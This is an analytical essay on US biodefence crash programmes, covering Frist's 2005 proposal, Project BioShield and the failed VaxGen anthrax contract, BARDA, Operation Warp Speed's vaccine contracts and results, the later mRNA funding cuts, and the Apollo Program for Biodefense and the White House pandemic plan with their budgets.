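Their two requests are hard to combine. Researchers need detailed knowledge of a virus to defend against it, and RNA interference works by matching the virus's genetic sequence. A vetting system could give approved laboratories access, but it would shut out others who might have better ideas, much as secrecy orders on wartime patents held back later inventions. In 2020, developers of COVID-19 vaccines started from a genome that Chinese scientists had made public. That example does not settle whether to publish the 1918 genome, because the 1918 virus was not circulating at the time and the benefit of publishing was less immediate.

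### Senator Frist's "Manhattan Project for the 21st century"

Bill Frist, a transplant surgeon and the Republican majority leader of the Senate, was in a much better position to obtain a programme, and he spent much of 2005 asking for one. In January he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the world needed something that "even dwarfs the Manhattan project", as Dawn's *Manhattan project proposed to fight bio terror* reported. He gave versions of the speech at Harvard, at the Bohemian Grove in California and on Nantucket.

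In the Nantucket version, *Frist Calls For Manhattan Project For The 21st Century* (2005), Frist wanted the country to be able to detect, identify and model any emerging infection, develop a vaccine and a cure, and then manufacture, distribute and administer them in time. He asked for "substantial increases" in support for basic research, medical education, emergency capacity and public health, and for secure stores of treatments and vaccines.

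Frist named no total sum. California Healthline's *Frist Supports Biodefense Initiative To Combat Bioterrorism*, summarising a New York Times article, noted that he had not prepared a cost estimate. The Harvard Crimson found no specific policies or programmes in the speech. But in *A Storm for Which We Were Unprepared*, the text of the Harvard lecture that appeared during the COVID-19 pandemic, Frist asks for 20 "multi-billion dollar" research institutions, two or three times as much medical education, and emergency hospital capacity larger by orders of magnitude. Even at $2 billion each, the institutions alone would cost $40 billion, nearly twice the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project.

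Frist thought researchers could anticipate only a small proportion of the possible threats, which is a good reason to build general capacity instead of developing one drug at a time. But he also promised an effort that, "once accomplished, is done". Defence against every future infection can never be finished, and even defence against one disease needs upkeep, because the government has to replace vaccine as it expires. GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007) calculated that anthrax vaccine worth about $123 million would expire in the national stockpile in 2008, and another $106 million worth in 2009. GAO wanted the health department to pass older doses to the armed forces, which used the vaccine routinely. The department replied that this would save at most $25 million a year and that the money spent on expired doses was not necessarily wasted.

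Elements of Frist's proposal were already in Senate bills when he spoke, but the programme he described never appeared. He wrote that "we did not prepare" in *A Storm For Which We Are Entirely Unprepared* (2022).

### How Project BioShield worked

Congress had by then chosen a narrower approach. President George W. Bush proposed Project BioShield in 2003, after drug companies said the market for treatments against rare agents such as anthrax was too small. Gottron (2003) reports in *Project BioShield* that Bush asked for a permanent, indefinite appropriation, which would have let the programme keep buying without returning to Congress for money. Congress provided a fixed sum instead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*, a 2004 spending law set aside $5.593 billion for the ten fiscal years to 2013. The Project BioShield Act itself, which gave detailed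 authority to spend the money, followed in July 2004.

The fund averaged about $560 million a year. That was roughly 0.005% of GDP in 2004, or about a fortieth of what Kurzweil had asked for in cash terms. The government could use it to buy medical countermeasures through these steps:

1. The Department of Homeland Security determined that an agent, such as anthrax or smallpox, posed a material threat to national security.
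2. The secretaries of health and homeland security recommended a purchase, and the President approved it.
3. The health department signed a contract for a set number of doses at a set price. It could do this up to eight years before it expected the product to receive a licence.
4. The company finished developing the product, largely at its own expense.
5. If the product met the requirements on time, the government paid on delivery. If it did not, the government could cancel the contract and pay nothing.

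GAO distinguishes between market risk, the chance that nobody will buy a developer's successful product, and development risk, the chance that the product will fail. BioShield reduced only market risk.

Suppose a company has a probability $p$ of success, will receive $V$ if it delivers, and must spend $C$ on development before it receives any payment. Leaving aside manufacturing costs and delay, the contract is worth accepting only if $pV > C$. BioShield raised $V$ from an unknown and possibly tiny amount to a sum fixed by contract. It did not raise $p$ or lower $C$. A large drug company could cover $C$ from its own funds, but a small one had to persuade investors to provide it.

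### The VaxGen contract

The existing anthrax vaccine, BioThrax, required six doses over 18 months and then a booster every year. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a part of NIH, wanted a vaccine that needed no more than three doses. In September 2002 it gave development contracts to two companies, VaxGen in the United States and Avecia in Britain. NIAID funded both because vaccines often fail in development, and it reimbursed the companies' costs because nobody could predict them accurately.

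On 4 November 2004 the health department switched to the BioShield method and ordered 75 million doses from VaxGen alone, for $877.5 million ($879 million according to the Congressional Research Service). VaxGen was still at least a year from finishing its phase 2 trials, which test a vaccine's dose and safety in a larger group of people, and was still checking whether the vaccine would remain stable in storage. GAO applies the two-year deadline to 25 million doses in some passages and to all 75 million in others. It considered both targets unrealistic even for a large manufacturer.

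Those involved gave GAO very different estimates of the chance of success. Multiplying each by the value of the contract gives the payment that a company could expect on average:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of success | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| A health department official | 80–90% | $702–790 million |
| Industry experts, for a typical product at that stage | 30% | $263 million |
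| VaxGen | 10–15% | $88–132 million |

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimated that developing a vaccine cost between $500 million and $1.2 billion. VaxGen needed less because NIAID had paid for earlier work and the company could deliver before it had a full licence. Given VaxGen's own estimate of its odds, the contract still looks like a poor bet. VaxGen officials said they had counted on the department to be flexible about the schedule. GAO published these odds after the project had failed, so hindsight may have influenced them, and the department says the plans VaxGen submitted in 2004 projected success. If VaxGen privately expected to fail, the fixed price gave it little reason to admit this before signing.

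VaxGen was also unsure what it had to deliver. The BioShield Act let the government use unapproved products in an emergency, but the FDA didn't issue its first draft guidance on the evidence needed for such use until June 2005, seven months after the contract. NIAID had assumed that a BioShield product would need to be about 30% of the way to a licence, but it thought the guidance described one that was 85% to 90% of the way there. VaxGen estimated that the extra testing would take significant additional resources.

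Meanwhile, the government bought 10 million doses of BioThrax as a stopgap. In January 2006 the FDA told VaxGen that doctors would use its unlicensed vaccine only after the licensed BioThrax ran out. VaxGen believed this had raised the standard its vaccine had to meet. The health department denied this but agreed that the purchase had made VaxGen's vaccine less likely to be used.

In May 2006 Keith Rhodes, GAO's chief technologist, criticised the contract before Congress. Government Executive's *Continuing flaws in anthrax programs cited* (2006) reports that he complained the department had bought the vaccine before VaxGen completed its safety tests, left little room for delay and put the entire financial burden on the company. The department extended the deadline that month. In November the FDA stopped VaxGen from starting its next trial because the company had not shown that the vaccine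 was stable enough. The department cancelled the contract in December.

The health department rejected much of GAO's criticism. It argued that Congress had designed BioShield for unfinished products, that the danger of another attack justified the risk, and that VaxGen should have asked the FDA about emergency use before December 2005. GAO answered that the department had three years after the attacks to assess the problems properly.

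A crash programme has to take risks, as the health department said. But Groves took his technical risks with public money, and he had several ways of making fuel. The department ordered from one company, whose staff never exceeded 120 and whose chief scientist left during critical trials. NIAID continued to support Avecia's vaccine, but Avecia had no purchase contract.

Payment on delivery protected the taxpayer. VaxGen kept only about $2 million, for security improvements the government had required. But the country had waited two years for a vaccine it did not get, and in an emergency such a delay could do far more harm than losing the full price of the contract.

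### BARDA and payment before delivery

The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act became law in December 2006, the same month that the government's vaccine contract with VaxGen ended. It allowed the government to pay up to half of a BioShield contract's value before delivery, as companies reached agreed milestones. It also created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) within the health department. BARDA could pay companies to develop products that were not ready for a BioShield purchase, filling the gap between NIAID's early research and the stockpile.

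Under the new rules, the government took on some of the development risk, so it would lose more money when a product failed. A contract like VaxGen's could have paid out nearly $440 million before the company delivered any doses. But companies without large reserves could afford to continue, and officials had a reason to check progress at every milestone. The government later combined development funding with advance purchases on a far larger scale in Operation Warp Speed, its COVID-19 vaccine programme.

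BARDA's new powers did not come with enough new money. Until fiscal year 2014, Congress paid for its work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats by taking money out of the BioShield fund. The Congressional Research Service's figures show what happened to the original $5.6 billion:

| Use of the ten-year fund | Amount |
|---|---|
| Buying countermeasures | about $3.3 billion |
| Advanced development through BARDA | $1,825 million |
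| Basic research at NIAID | $304 million |
| Pandemic influenza | $137 million |
| Cancelled by Congress | $25 million |

Moving money to BARDA made sense because the government could not buy products that nobody had finished developing. But the fund was supposed to remain available for ten years, so companies had valued it for helping them attract investors. The transfers showed that Congress could still take the money back. From 2014 Congress returned to annual appropriations, beginning with $255 million for BioShield purchases and $415 million for BARDA.

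BioShield did buy useful products after the VaxGen contract failed. By 2014 it had bought, among other things, 24 million doses of a smallpox vaccine for people who could not safely take the older one, and 200,000 doses of a botulism antitoxin. It also spent $700 million on BioThrax, the vaccine that VaxGen's was supposed to improve on. It had bought nothing specifically for Ebola or plague, although both were on the government's list of material threats.

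## Operation Warp Speed, 2020–2021

When COVID-19 reached the United States in January 2020, the government had an agency, BARDA, that could pay companies while they were still developing a vaccine, but it had no programme large enough for a pandemic. On 15 May the health and defence departments announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint effort to develop, manufacture and distribute COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. The FDA authorised the first vaccine for emergency use on 11 December, 210 days later. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* likens the operation to the Manhattan Project. Operation Warp Speed is the most recent crash programme in biodefence, cybersecurity or AI to deliver its main product.

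### Six candidates on three platforms

Like the Manhattan Project, Warp Speed pursued several approaches at once. Officials chose among platforms, which are general methods of making vaccines that developers can adapt to new diseases. All the candidates trained the immune system to recognise the spike protein, which the coronavirus uses to enter human cells. The mRNA vaccines, from Moderna and from Pfizer with its German partner BioNTech, carry genetic instructions that a person's cells use to make the protein. Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, and AstraZeneca put the instructions inside a harmless virus. Novavax and Sanofi (working with GSK) manufactured the protein itself.

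According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a vaccine candidate needed promising data from animals or early human trials, and a good chance of starting its large final (phase 3) trial between July and November 2020. Its developer also had to show that it could reliably make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. Officials planned to use four vaccine platforms but never announced a candidate for the fourth, which uses a weakened virus that can still reproduce.

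The results justified funding several platforms. Only the protein platform had a record in licensed vaccines, yet both protein vaccines were slow. Both mRNA vaccines, on a platform that no licensed vaccine had used, received authorisation within a week of each other. Backing only the proven technology would have meant a much longer wait. Six candidates are too few to prove much, but the pattern suggests that much of the risk came from the platform rather than the company. If so, funding six candidates on one platform would have been much riskier than spreading them across three.

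### Testing and manufacturing at the same time

Vaccine developers usually finish one stage before paying for the next, because the later stages are expensive and would be wasted if an earlier one failed. Under Warp Speed they overlapped the stages. One company told GAO that reviewing its phase 2 data before starting phase 3 would normally take six months, but this time took three weeks. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 got there before completing phase 1. At least half started human trials before finishing certain animal studies, and relied on earlier vaccines from the same platform or ran the animal studies alongside the trials.

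All six still checked safety and immune response in a small number of people before moving on to thousands. The phase 3 trials had 30,000 to 50,000 participants each, according to *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response* (Perna, 2021), the Senate testimony of the general who ran the operation. Planners used epidemic forecasts to choose trial sites, since a trial produces results sooner where more people are catching the virus. The first two vaccines showed about 95% efficacy, with a median of two months' follow-up. A normal licence application has at least six months of safety data, although the FDA says most adverse events appear within about six weeks.

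Because of the hurry, one company had no time to find the lowest effective dose, so it picked the dose most likely to work and accepted that this might be more than people needed. When manufacturing capacity limits supply, a dose twice as large as necessary halves the number of people the vaccine can protect.

Meanwhile the companies were making doses that they might have to throw away. This risked money but not public safety, because the public could not receive the vaccine until the FDA had reviewed the trials. Suppose the early doses cost $W$, the vaccine has a probability $p$ of succeeding, and having the doses ready on the day of authorisation is worth $B$. If the vaccine succeeds, the buyer would have paid $W$ anyway, so early manufacturing is worthwhile when $pB > (1-p)W$. For an order of $1.2 billion and a 30% chance of success, $B$ must be more than $2.8 billion. Congress had approved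 over $2 trillion in a single relief law in March 2020, so shortening the emergency even slightly could be worth that much.

### Who carried the risk

Each company's first production order was for 100 million doses. The terms below come from GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021).

| Company | Platform | First production order | Payment | Status on 27 March 2021 |
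|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | mRNA | $1.95 billion | On delivery, after authorisation | Authorised 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion | At milestones | Authorised 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen | Viral vector | $1.0 billion | At milestones | Authorised 27 February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | At milestones | First phase 3 results announced |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | At milestones | In phase 3 |
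| Sanofi | Protein | $1.8 billion | At milestones | In phase 2 |

Pfizer's contract, like VaxGen's, left the risk of failure with the company. But Pfizer could afford to lose its development costs and chose to pay them itself.

The health department gave Moderna, which had never sold a product, $430 million in April for trials and other development work. In August it ordered 100 million doses, with payments due at milestones whether or not the FDA had authorised the vaccine. The price was $12.25 a dose, plus a $3 bonus per dose for winning authorisation by the end of January 2021, which Moderna earned. Including the $430 million, these doses cost at least $19.55 each, slightly more than Pfizer's price of $19.50. The bigger difference between the two contracts was that the government would have lost the money it had paid Moderna if that vaccine had failed, whereas Pfizer would have borne the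 loss on its own vaccine.

The government got some control in return for taking the risk. The five companies that accepted development money let federal staff into their factories. They also agreed that another manufacturer could make the vaccine for the government if they stopped production for business reasons. Pfizer agreed to neither condition. The right to use another manufacturer did not cover steep price rises, but defence officials told GAO that competition made price gouging unlikely. *If Left Unchecked* (Ramachandran, 2023) recounts that Moderna planned to raise its price by nearly 400% even though government scientists had contributed to the vaccine, and that its chief executive had to defend the plan before a Senate committee in 2023.

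By April 2021 the government had contracted for 1.2 billion doses. About 500 million of them were from AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, whose vaccines were not authorised in the United States at the time. Sanofi had to delay large-scale manufacturing after disappointing results in its first trial. Novavax's vaccine was authorised in July 2022. AstraZeneca's and Sanofi's never were, though AstraZeneca's was widely used abroad.

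### A scientist, a general and the supply chain

Moncef Slaoui, who had run vaccine research at GSK, was the operation's chief adviser, and General Gustave Perna was its chief operating officer. Below them, each product had its own leader, who could release money quickly and move the work to the next stage. *Maintaining Warp Speed* reports that vaccine developers preferred this to the government's usual arrangement, in which several agencies share responsibility for medical countermeasures. The developers were not neutral, since they were receiving the money, but it was their work that the arrangement was supposed to speed up.

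The defence department had a small team of about 100 service members and civilians. Army engineers oversaw construction at vaccine plants, and officials asked for 16 defence staff to serve as quality inspectors at two sites that could not hire enough people. The operation also bought more than a billion needles and syringes and rehearsed deliveries with the states. Perna told the Senate that shipments of both mRNA vaccines began within 24 hours of authorisation.

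Materials were harder to obtain. One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that had usually arrived within a week. By December 2020 the government had applied the Defense Production Act to 18 supply contracts. This 1950 law lets agencies move their orders to the front of a supplier's queue, much as Groves's priority rating did.

Priority orders do not create more chemicals or glass vials, though. By March 2021 officials had information that the ratings were starting to crowd out makers of other life-saving medicines and the seasonal flu vaccine. The health department mostly blamed worldwide demand. Both explanations are probably partly right, and the problem would get worse if a government gave top priority to several crash programmes at once.

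### The missed target

Operation Warp Speed had a clear goal, a vaccine, but officials gave different quantities and deadlines for it. At the launch in May 2020, Slaoui predicted "a few hundred million doses" by the end of the year, which BioCentury judged too optimistic by an order of magnitude. The health department's formal goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. Perna's stated objective was tens of millions of doses by the end of 2020 and enough to vaccinate 300 million people by mid-2021. Since the first two vaccines needed two doses each, vaccinating that many people could take twice as many doses as the formal goal.

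Towards the end of 2020, the government aimed to distribute 40 million vaccine doses, enough for 20 million people, according to The Independent. CBS News reported that in late December officials changed their pledge from vaccinating 20 million people to making doses available to them.

By 30 December the government had distributed about 12.4 million doses, and health workers had given about 2.8 million, according to GAO. That was 31% of the target for distribution and 14% of the target for people vaccinated. Perna later told the Senate that the operation had delivered more than 20 million doses by the end of the year. He may have been counting doses that officials had allocated to states but not yet shipped.

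Some of the shortfall came from manufacturing, which took longer to expand than planners had hoped. But fewer than a quarter of the doses shipped had been given. Perna said vaccination was outside the operation's mission. That work fell mostly to state and local health services that were already struggling with the pandemic. Many of these services did not know how many doses they would receive or when. The federal government had made about $340 million available for their preparations, less than 3% of what it had by then committed to Warp Speed's vaccines. It scheduled $140 million of this for 15 December, the day after vaccinations began.

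Production then improved quickly. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021 and 226 million by 29 March. By then they were averaging 24 million a week, enough to take the total past 300 million in late April. The operation therefore missed its early deadlines by months but was ahead of its mid-2021 deadline, at least if the goal was 300 million doses.

### Costs and benefits

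Published totals for Warp Speed differ because they cover different dates and products. The two departments had committed about $13 billion to vaccines by the end of 2020 and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021. Perna's figure of more than $31 billion in contracts also covers treatments. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* puts vaccine purchase orders alone at $29.2 billion. Even if the government had spent $31 billion in one year, that would have been about 0.15% of GDP, less than half the peak share of either the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

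Perna also gave the Senate an estimate of lives saved, but only for antibody treatments. Between 300,000 and 470,000 high-risk patients had received them since November 2020, and the treatments cut the risk of hospitalisation by 70%. He estimated that they had prevented up to 22,000 hospitalisations and 9,000 deaths. At $23,558 per stay, the average Medicare payment for a COVID-19 hospitalisation, this saved up to $518 million. If he used the higher patient number and the same 70% for deaths, his estimate implies that without treatment about 7% of these patients would have gone to hospital and nearly 3% would have died. Those rates are believable for high-risk patients, but the totals are upper limits and come from the person in charge of the programme.

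For the vaccines, it is easier to calculate how many deaths the operation had to prevent to justify its cost. American agencies often value a prevented death at roughly $10 million in cost-benefit analyses. At that value, preventing 3,100 deaths would justify spending $31 billion. The country had recorded over 545,000 COVID-19 deaths by late March 2021, and thousands of people were dying every day that winter, so the operation needed to make only a small difference to the timing or supply of vaccines. Not all the lives the vaccines saved can be credited to the operation, because some of the vaccines would have arrived without it.

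### What existed before Warp Speed

Chinese authorities shared the virus's genome around 11 January 2020. Within two days, scientists at Moderna and NIH had settled on the sequence for their vaccine. The first volunteer received it on 16 March, two months before Warp Speed began.

Vaccine developers could work quickly because most of the science had already been done. *How Did We Get Here* traces publicly funded work on mRNA back to its discovery in 1961. Researchers synthesised it in the 1980s, and French scientists produced the first mRNA vaccines in 1993. Developers also relied on decades of work on stabilising the molecule and on the tiny fat particles that carry it into cells, as *Rapid growth in the COVID-19 era* explains. Researchers had learned from studies of earlier coronaviruses to target the spike protein and hold it in the shape the immune system needs to recognise.

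Private investors had also taken a long risk. BioNTech and Moderna each spent about ten years on research without a product on the market, according to *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*. The same program in 1990 could not have bought an mRNA vaccine, however much the government spent.

Warp Speed's contribution is hardest to judge in the case of Pfizer's vaccine. It was the first to be authorised, and the American government paid nothing towards its development, though Germany supported Pfizer's partner, BioNTech. Pfizer would probably have finished its trials at about the same time without Warp Speed. But the purchase order guaranteed the company $1.95 billion in sales if the vaccine worked, and it also benefited from priority access to supplies.

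Warp Speed's contribution to Moderna's vaccine is clearer, because federal money paid for its trials and for manufacturing before authorisation. Without Warp Speed, the United States would probably still have had an authorised vaccine around the end of 2020, but with far fewer doses in the following months and no alternative if Pfizer's vaccine had failed.

### From Project NextGen to the mRNA cuts

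The Biden administration dropped the name Warp Speed in January 2021, but the two departments continued the work. *Maintaining Warp Speed* criticises the operation as temporary, reactive and specific to COVID-19. Once it had the first vaccines, the operation turned from research to buying and distributing them, and gave little attention to future needs.

The health department launched Project NextGen in April 2023 with about $5 billion. The project funded longer-lasting antibodies, vaccines that might block infection in the nose and throat, and vaccines against a wider range of coronaviruses. That made it less reactive than Warp Speed, but a programme limited to coronaviruses would do little against a flu pandemic. In May 2025, under a new administration, the department announced Generation Gold Standard, which would use a much older method to develop broad vaccines from whole inactivated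 viruses.

The same month, the department cancelled its bird flu work with Moderna. Undark's *Under Trump, mRNA Skepticism Threatens a Promising Technology* (2026) values the contract at $766 million, while Fierce Biotech's *Moderna R&D spend shrunk 31% in 2025 amid major pipeline reorg* (2026) gives $590 million. The lower figure seems to leave out an earlier award of $176 million. In August the department also ended 22 mRNA projects at BARDA, worth nearly $500 million. BARDA had until recently been the main funder of mRNA research on viral vaccines, according to *Balancing Innovation and Equity*.

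Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that mRNA vaccines carried more risks than benefits and failed to protect well against respiratory infections. Protection against infection did fade as the coronavirus mutated, but developers can update an mRNA vaccine quickly, which is the main reason to want the platform ready for an unknown virus. Bill Moss, who directs the International Vaccine Access Center, made this point when he called the cuts "tragic".

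Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, gave a different reason in February 2026. He said he believed in the technology, but that companies had made over $50 billion from mRNA vaccines and could "fund their own research", as BioSpace's *FDA’s Makary Backs mRNA Vaccines* (2026) reports. This argument is reasonable for products with paying customers, such as seasonal vaccines or cancer treatments, but much weaker for pandemic vaccines, which may never have a market. Moderna also earned most of its share of that money in earlier years, and its revenue fell 42% in 2025 to $1.9 billion. In January 2026 its chief executive said the company did not plan to invest in new phase 3 vaccine trials, blaming growing opposition to immunisation among American officials.

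Other funders have replaced only a little of the lost money. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international partnership, is giving Moderna $54 million, about 7% of the cancelled bird flu funding. Drew Weissman, a vaccine researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told Undark that the private contribution overall was "very minor".

American regulators are still willing to approve mRNA vaccines. In February 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's mRNA vaccine for seasonal flu, but reversed that decision a week later. In June, FDA scientists pointed out shortcomings in the data, according to Alvarado (2026), in *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine*, but the agency's advisory panel unanimously supported the vaccine. The FDA had approved it by mid-August, although Pecci (2026), in *FDA nod is just the first hurdle*, warns that public scepticism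 about mRNA could limit the vaccine's use.

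## The Apollo Program for Biodefense and what Congress paid for

In January 2021, a month after the first COVID-19 vaccinations, *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* proposed that the American government spend about $10 billion a year (roughly 0.04% of GDP) on defences against every kind of biological threat. The report came from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private, donor-funded group of former officials founded in 2014. Its chairs were Joseph Lieberman, a former senator, and Tom Ridge, a former secretary of homeland security. The commission claimed that this spending, together with reforms it had sought since 2015, would "effectively end the era of pandemic threats by 2030".

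The commission thought ending pandemics was more achievable than landing on the moon had been in 1961, because the basic science already existed. It saw Operation Warp Speed as a good start, but wanted a broader effort that would begin before an emergency. It asked for multiyear appropriations, a single budget for all the agencies involved, and a senior official on the National Security Council to lead the work.

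### Fifteen priorities and one budget figure

The commission listed 15 technology priorities. Four concern making and delivering vaccines and drugs, and seven concern detecting and tracking infections. Two would block transmission through better protective equipment and cleaner buildings. The last two would make laboratories safer and help investigators identify who carried out an attack.

To choose these priorities, the commission's staff interviewed 66 experts and held four roundtables. They used no quantitative methods, and the commission did not publish a cost for any of the 15 priorities. In 2021, the $10 billion figure was the cost of "even the most ambitious program". In April 2022, *The Athena Agenda*, the commission's progress review, described it as a minimum, to be added to existing biodefence funds.

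The main economic argument was that COVID-19 would cost the United States over $16 trillion. A ten-year programme costing $100 billion would therefore pay for itself even if it reduced the chance of one such pandemic by only about 0.6 percentage points ($100 billion divided by $16 trillion). But the same calculation would justify nearly any biodefence budget that did some good, so it can't establish that $10 billion a year is the right amount or which of the 15 priorities deserve it.

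### A vaccine for each viral family

Scientists often discover new viruses that infect people, but nearly all belong to known families. The commission counted 25 such families in 2021 and 26 in 2022. It wanted at least one vaccine candidate for each, so that developers would have a head start on any new virus from that family, as they had on COVID-19 because of earlier research on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses.

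The Biden administration adopted the same idea in a plan of its own, the White House's *American Pandemic Preparedness* (2021). Its scientific appendix describes the work roughly as follows:

1. Researchers choose a representative virus from each family, called a prototype pathogen.
2. They map its proteins and identify the ones a vaccine should target.
3. They test dozens of candidate vaccines in animals and look for measurable signs of protection, such as a certain level of antibodies.
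4. They give the best candidates to small groups of people to check safety and immune response.

The commission wanted developers to continue into large trials only for diseases that are already circulating. It would stop work on the others after the first human trials, since nobody can test whether a vaccine prevents a disease that isn't circulating.

It would be easy to check whether the government had 26 vaccine candidates, but much harder to know whether they would help. A vaccine against one virus may not work against others in its family, and decades of work on HIV have not produced a vaccine for even that one virus. The White House acknowledged that most of the 26 families are less well understood than coronaviruses or harder to control. Influenza viruses caused four of the 11 serious outbreaks it listed since 1918, and coronaviruses caused three, so a programme with limited money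 might do better to study those two families deeply than to cover all 26.

The vaccine and antiviral priorities also leave out bacteria, although the commission promised a defence against all biological threats. Anthrax, the disease spread in the 2001 attacks, is caused by bacteria. The commission warned in 2022 about growing resistance to antibiotics, but it did not add new antibiotics to its list of priorities.

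### Finding a pathogen without knowing what to look for

A standard PCR test detects a short stretch of genetic material from a particular pathogen, so it usually misses pathogens it wasn't designed to detect. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, and software compares the results with known organisms. This method can therefore detect a new or engineered virus before anyone has designed a test for it.

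The commission wanted sequencing to become routine in hospitals and in poorer regions where new diseases may emerge. This would require cheap, hand-held machines that need few chemicals and little sample preparation. The White House plan called for sequencing wastewater and samples from patients with unexplained fevers. Most of the genetic material in such samples comes from the patient or from harmless microbes, so finding a rare pathogen takes a lot of sequencing, and somebody has to decide which unfamiliar results are worth investigating.

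The United States was not close to this in 2022. The commission reported that American laboratories were sequencing about 1% of COVID-19 cases, compared with 9% in Britain. It blamed slow reporting, uneven use of laboratories and a fragmented health system, as well as the technology. It wanted a plan for "ubiquitous" sequencing within five years but did not define "ubiquitous".

Earlier detection also helps only if people act on it. BlueDot, a company that searches online information for signs of outbreaks, detected a cluster of cases in Wuhan on 30 December 2019. According to the commission, BlueDot warned its customers nine days before the World Health Organization alerted the world. Governments did not make good use of even the weeks after the official alert, and I expect this to limit the value of better sensors. For the detection priorities to be useful, somebody must have the authority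 to close a market or restrict travel on uncertain evidence, and the commission's technology list does not provide for that.

### Masks and indoor air

Protective equipment and clean air also work against unidentified pathogens. A good respirator filters particles whichever virus they carry, so it can be useful on the first day of an outbreak. The commission wanted equipment that people could sterilise and reuse, that fitted children as well as adults, and that manufacturers could make quickly from common materials. For buildings, it proposed air filtration, better airflow, sterilisation systems and self-disinfecting surfaces.

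In The New Atlantis' *The Case for a Pandemic Moonshot*, Tom Ridge and Asha George, the commission's executive director, compared indoor air safety with fire safety. Building codes already require protection against fire, and in some places against earthquakes and floods. Ridge and George argued that governments would have less reason to order lockdowns if indoor air were safe enough.

The work would be slow because most of the necessary equipment would belong to landlords, schools and transport companies, who would have to pay for and maintain it. The commission suggested starting with trials in high-risk buildings, then offering grants and tax credits, and finally changing regulations. In 2022 it proposed making new building codes a condition of federal homeland security grants to states and cities. But new codes mostly affect new buildings, and most of the buildings people will use in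 2030 already exist.

Some of its other deadlines seemed unrealistic. It proposed that Congress order the health department to develop next-generation protective equipment within a year of passing a law. A government competition for better masks had attracted 1,448 submissions, but a year is very little time to turn an idea into a product that manufacturers can make in large numbers.

### The White House plan

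The September 2021 plan would cost $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, on top of existing funding. The Hill's *White House unveils $65B pandemic preparedness plan* reported that a White House official called the effort "akin to an Apollo mission". The commission had published one figure for its programme, but the White House divided its total into 12 categories. Vaccines would get $24.2 billion, treatments $11.8 billion and diagnostic tests $5.0 billion, together 63% of the total. Protective equipment and cleaner buildings together would get $3.1 billion, or less than 5%.

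The White House also set goals that outsiders could check. Developers should be able to design and test a vaccine, and regulators to review it, within 100 days of a threat being recognised. Manufacturers should be able to produce enough for the United States within 130 days and for the world within 200. The plan gives the COVID-19 record as 314 days.

The 100-day goal is extremely ambitious. In 2020 the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine 65 days after the virus's genome became public. At that speed, a 100-day schedule would leave five weeks for all human trials and regulatory review. Research on a prototype could save time at the start, but a conventional phase 3 trial still has to wait until enough participants have caught the disease. The White House proposed larger trials that recruit people faster, and suggested that for an especially dangerous threat, regulators might have to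 accept an immune response in place of direct evidence of protection. The goal therefore depends partly on how much uncertainty the FDA and the public would tolerate, and research funding has limited influence on that.

The production goals have a similar problem. The White House calculated that Pfizer and BioNTech's five factories would need about three years to make 20 billion doses. If researchers could cut each dose to a tenth of its size, this would fall to under four months. That is still slightly longer than the 100 days between the first goal and the last, so companies would need more factories or would have to start production before authorisation. The plan called for factories to make other products, such as cancer vaccines, in normal times and switch over in an emergency, and it ruled out keeping them idle until a pandemic.

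The plan proposed a "Mission Control" office in the health department to manage all this. Congress would appropriate the money to this office, which could move funds between projects and would report publicly on progress. The administration was apparently still discussing where to put the office, according to The Hill. The commission wanted the leadership in the White House instead, where the programme's head would have had more influence over the defence and agriculture departments.

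### What Congress paid for

In July 2021, before the plan appeared, Elizabeth Warren and other senators called for at least $30 billion, as NY1 (2021) reported. The White House asked for at least $15 billion immediately, according to ASCP's *Biden Administration Seeking $65B For Future Pandemic Preparedness* (2021). It hoped to get part of the money through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass some spending bills by a simple majority. The reconciliation bill that eventually passed, the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, did not fund the plan.

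In March 2022 the administration instead requested $88.2 billion in mandatory funding, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2022). Congress would provide the money for five years in one law rather than decide the amount annually. The health department's preparedness office would get $40 billion, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) $28 billion, NIH $12.1 billion and the FDA $1.6 billion. Another $6.5 billion would go to the State Department and the foreign aid agency. The fact sheet didn't mention Mission Control.

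The successive requests were for quite different amounts:

| Request | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, January 2021 | about $100 billion | 10 years | about $10 billion |
| American Jobs Plan, March 2021 | $30 billion | 4 years | $7.5 billion |
| White House plan, September 2021 | $65.3 billion | 7–10 years | $6.5–9.3 billion |
| President's budget, March 2022 | $88.2 billion | 5 years | $17.6 billion |
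| President's budgets, 2023 and 2024 | $20 billion | 5 years | $4 billion |

(These overlap, since the White House folded the American Jobs Plan's proposal into its September plan.)

The 2022 request would have been difficult to spend well. The preparedness office, ASPR, was asking for $3.6 billion for its ordinary work that year, nearly half a billion more than the year before. An extra $8 billion a year would have more than tripled its budget. The timing was also poor. Bloomberg Government's *HEALTH CARE BRIEFING* noted that Congress was already deadlocked over more than $22 billion that the White House wanted for the ongoing pandemic.

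Congress did not approve the mandatory funding or the smaller requests that followed. The 2022 request included $4.5 billion for a new pandemic fund at the World Bank. The fund opened later that year with an initial American contribution of $450 million.

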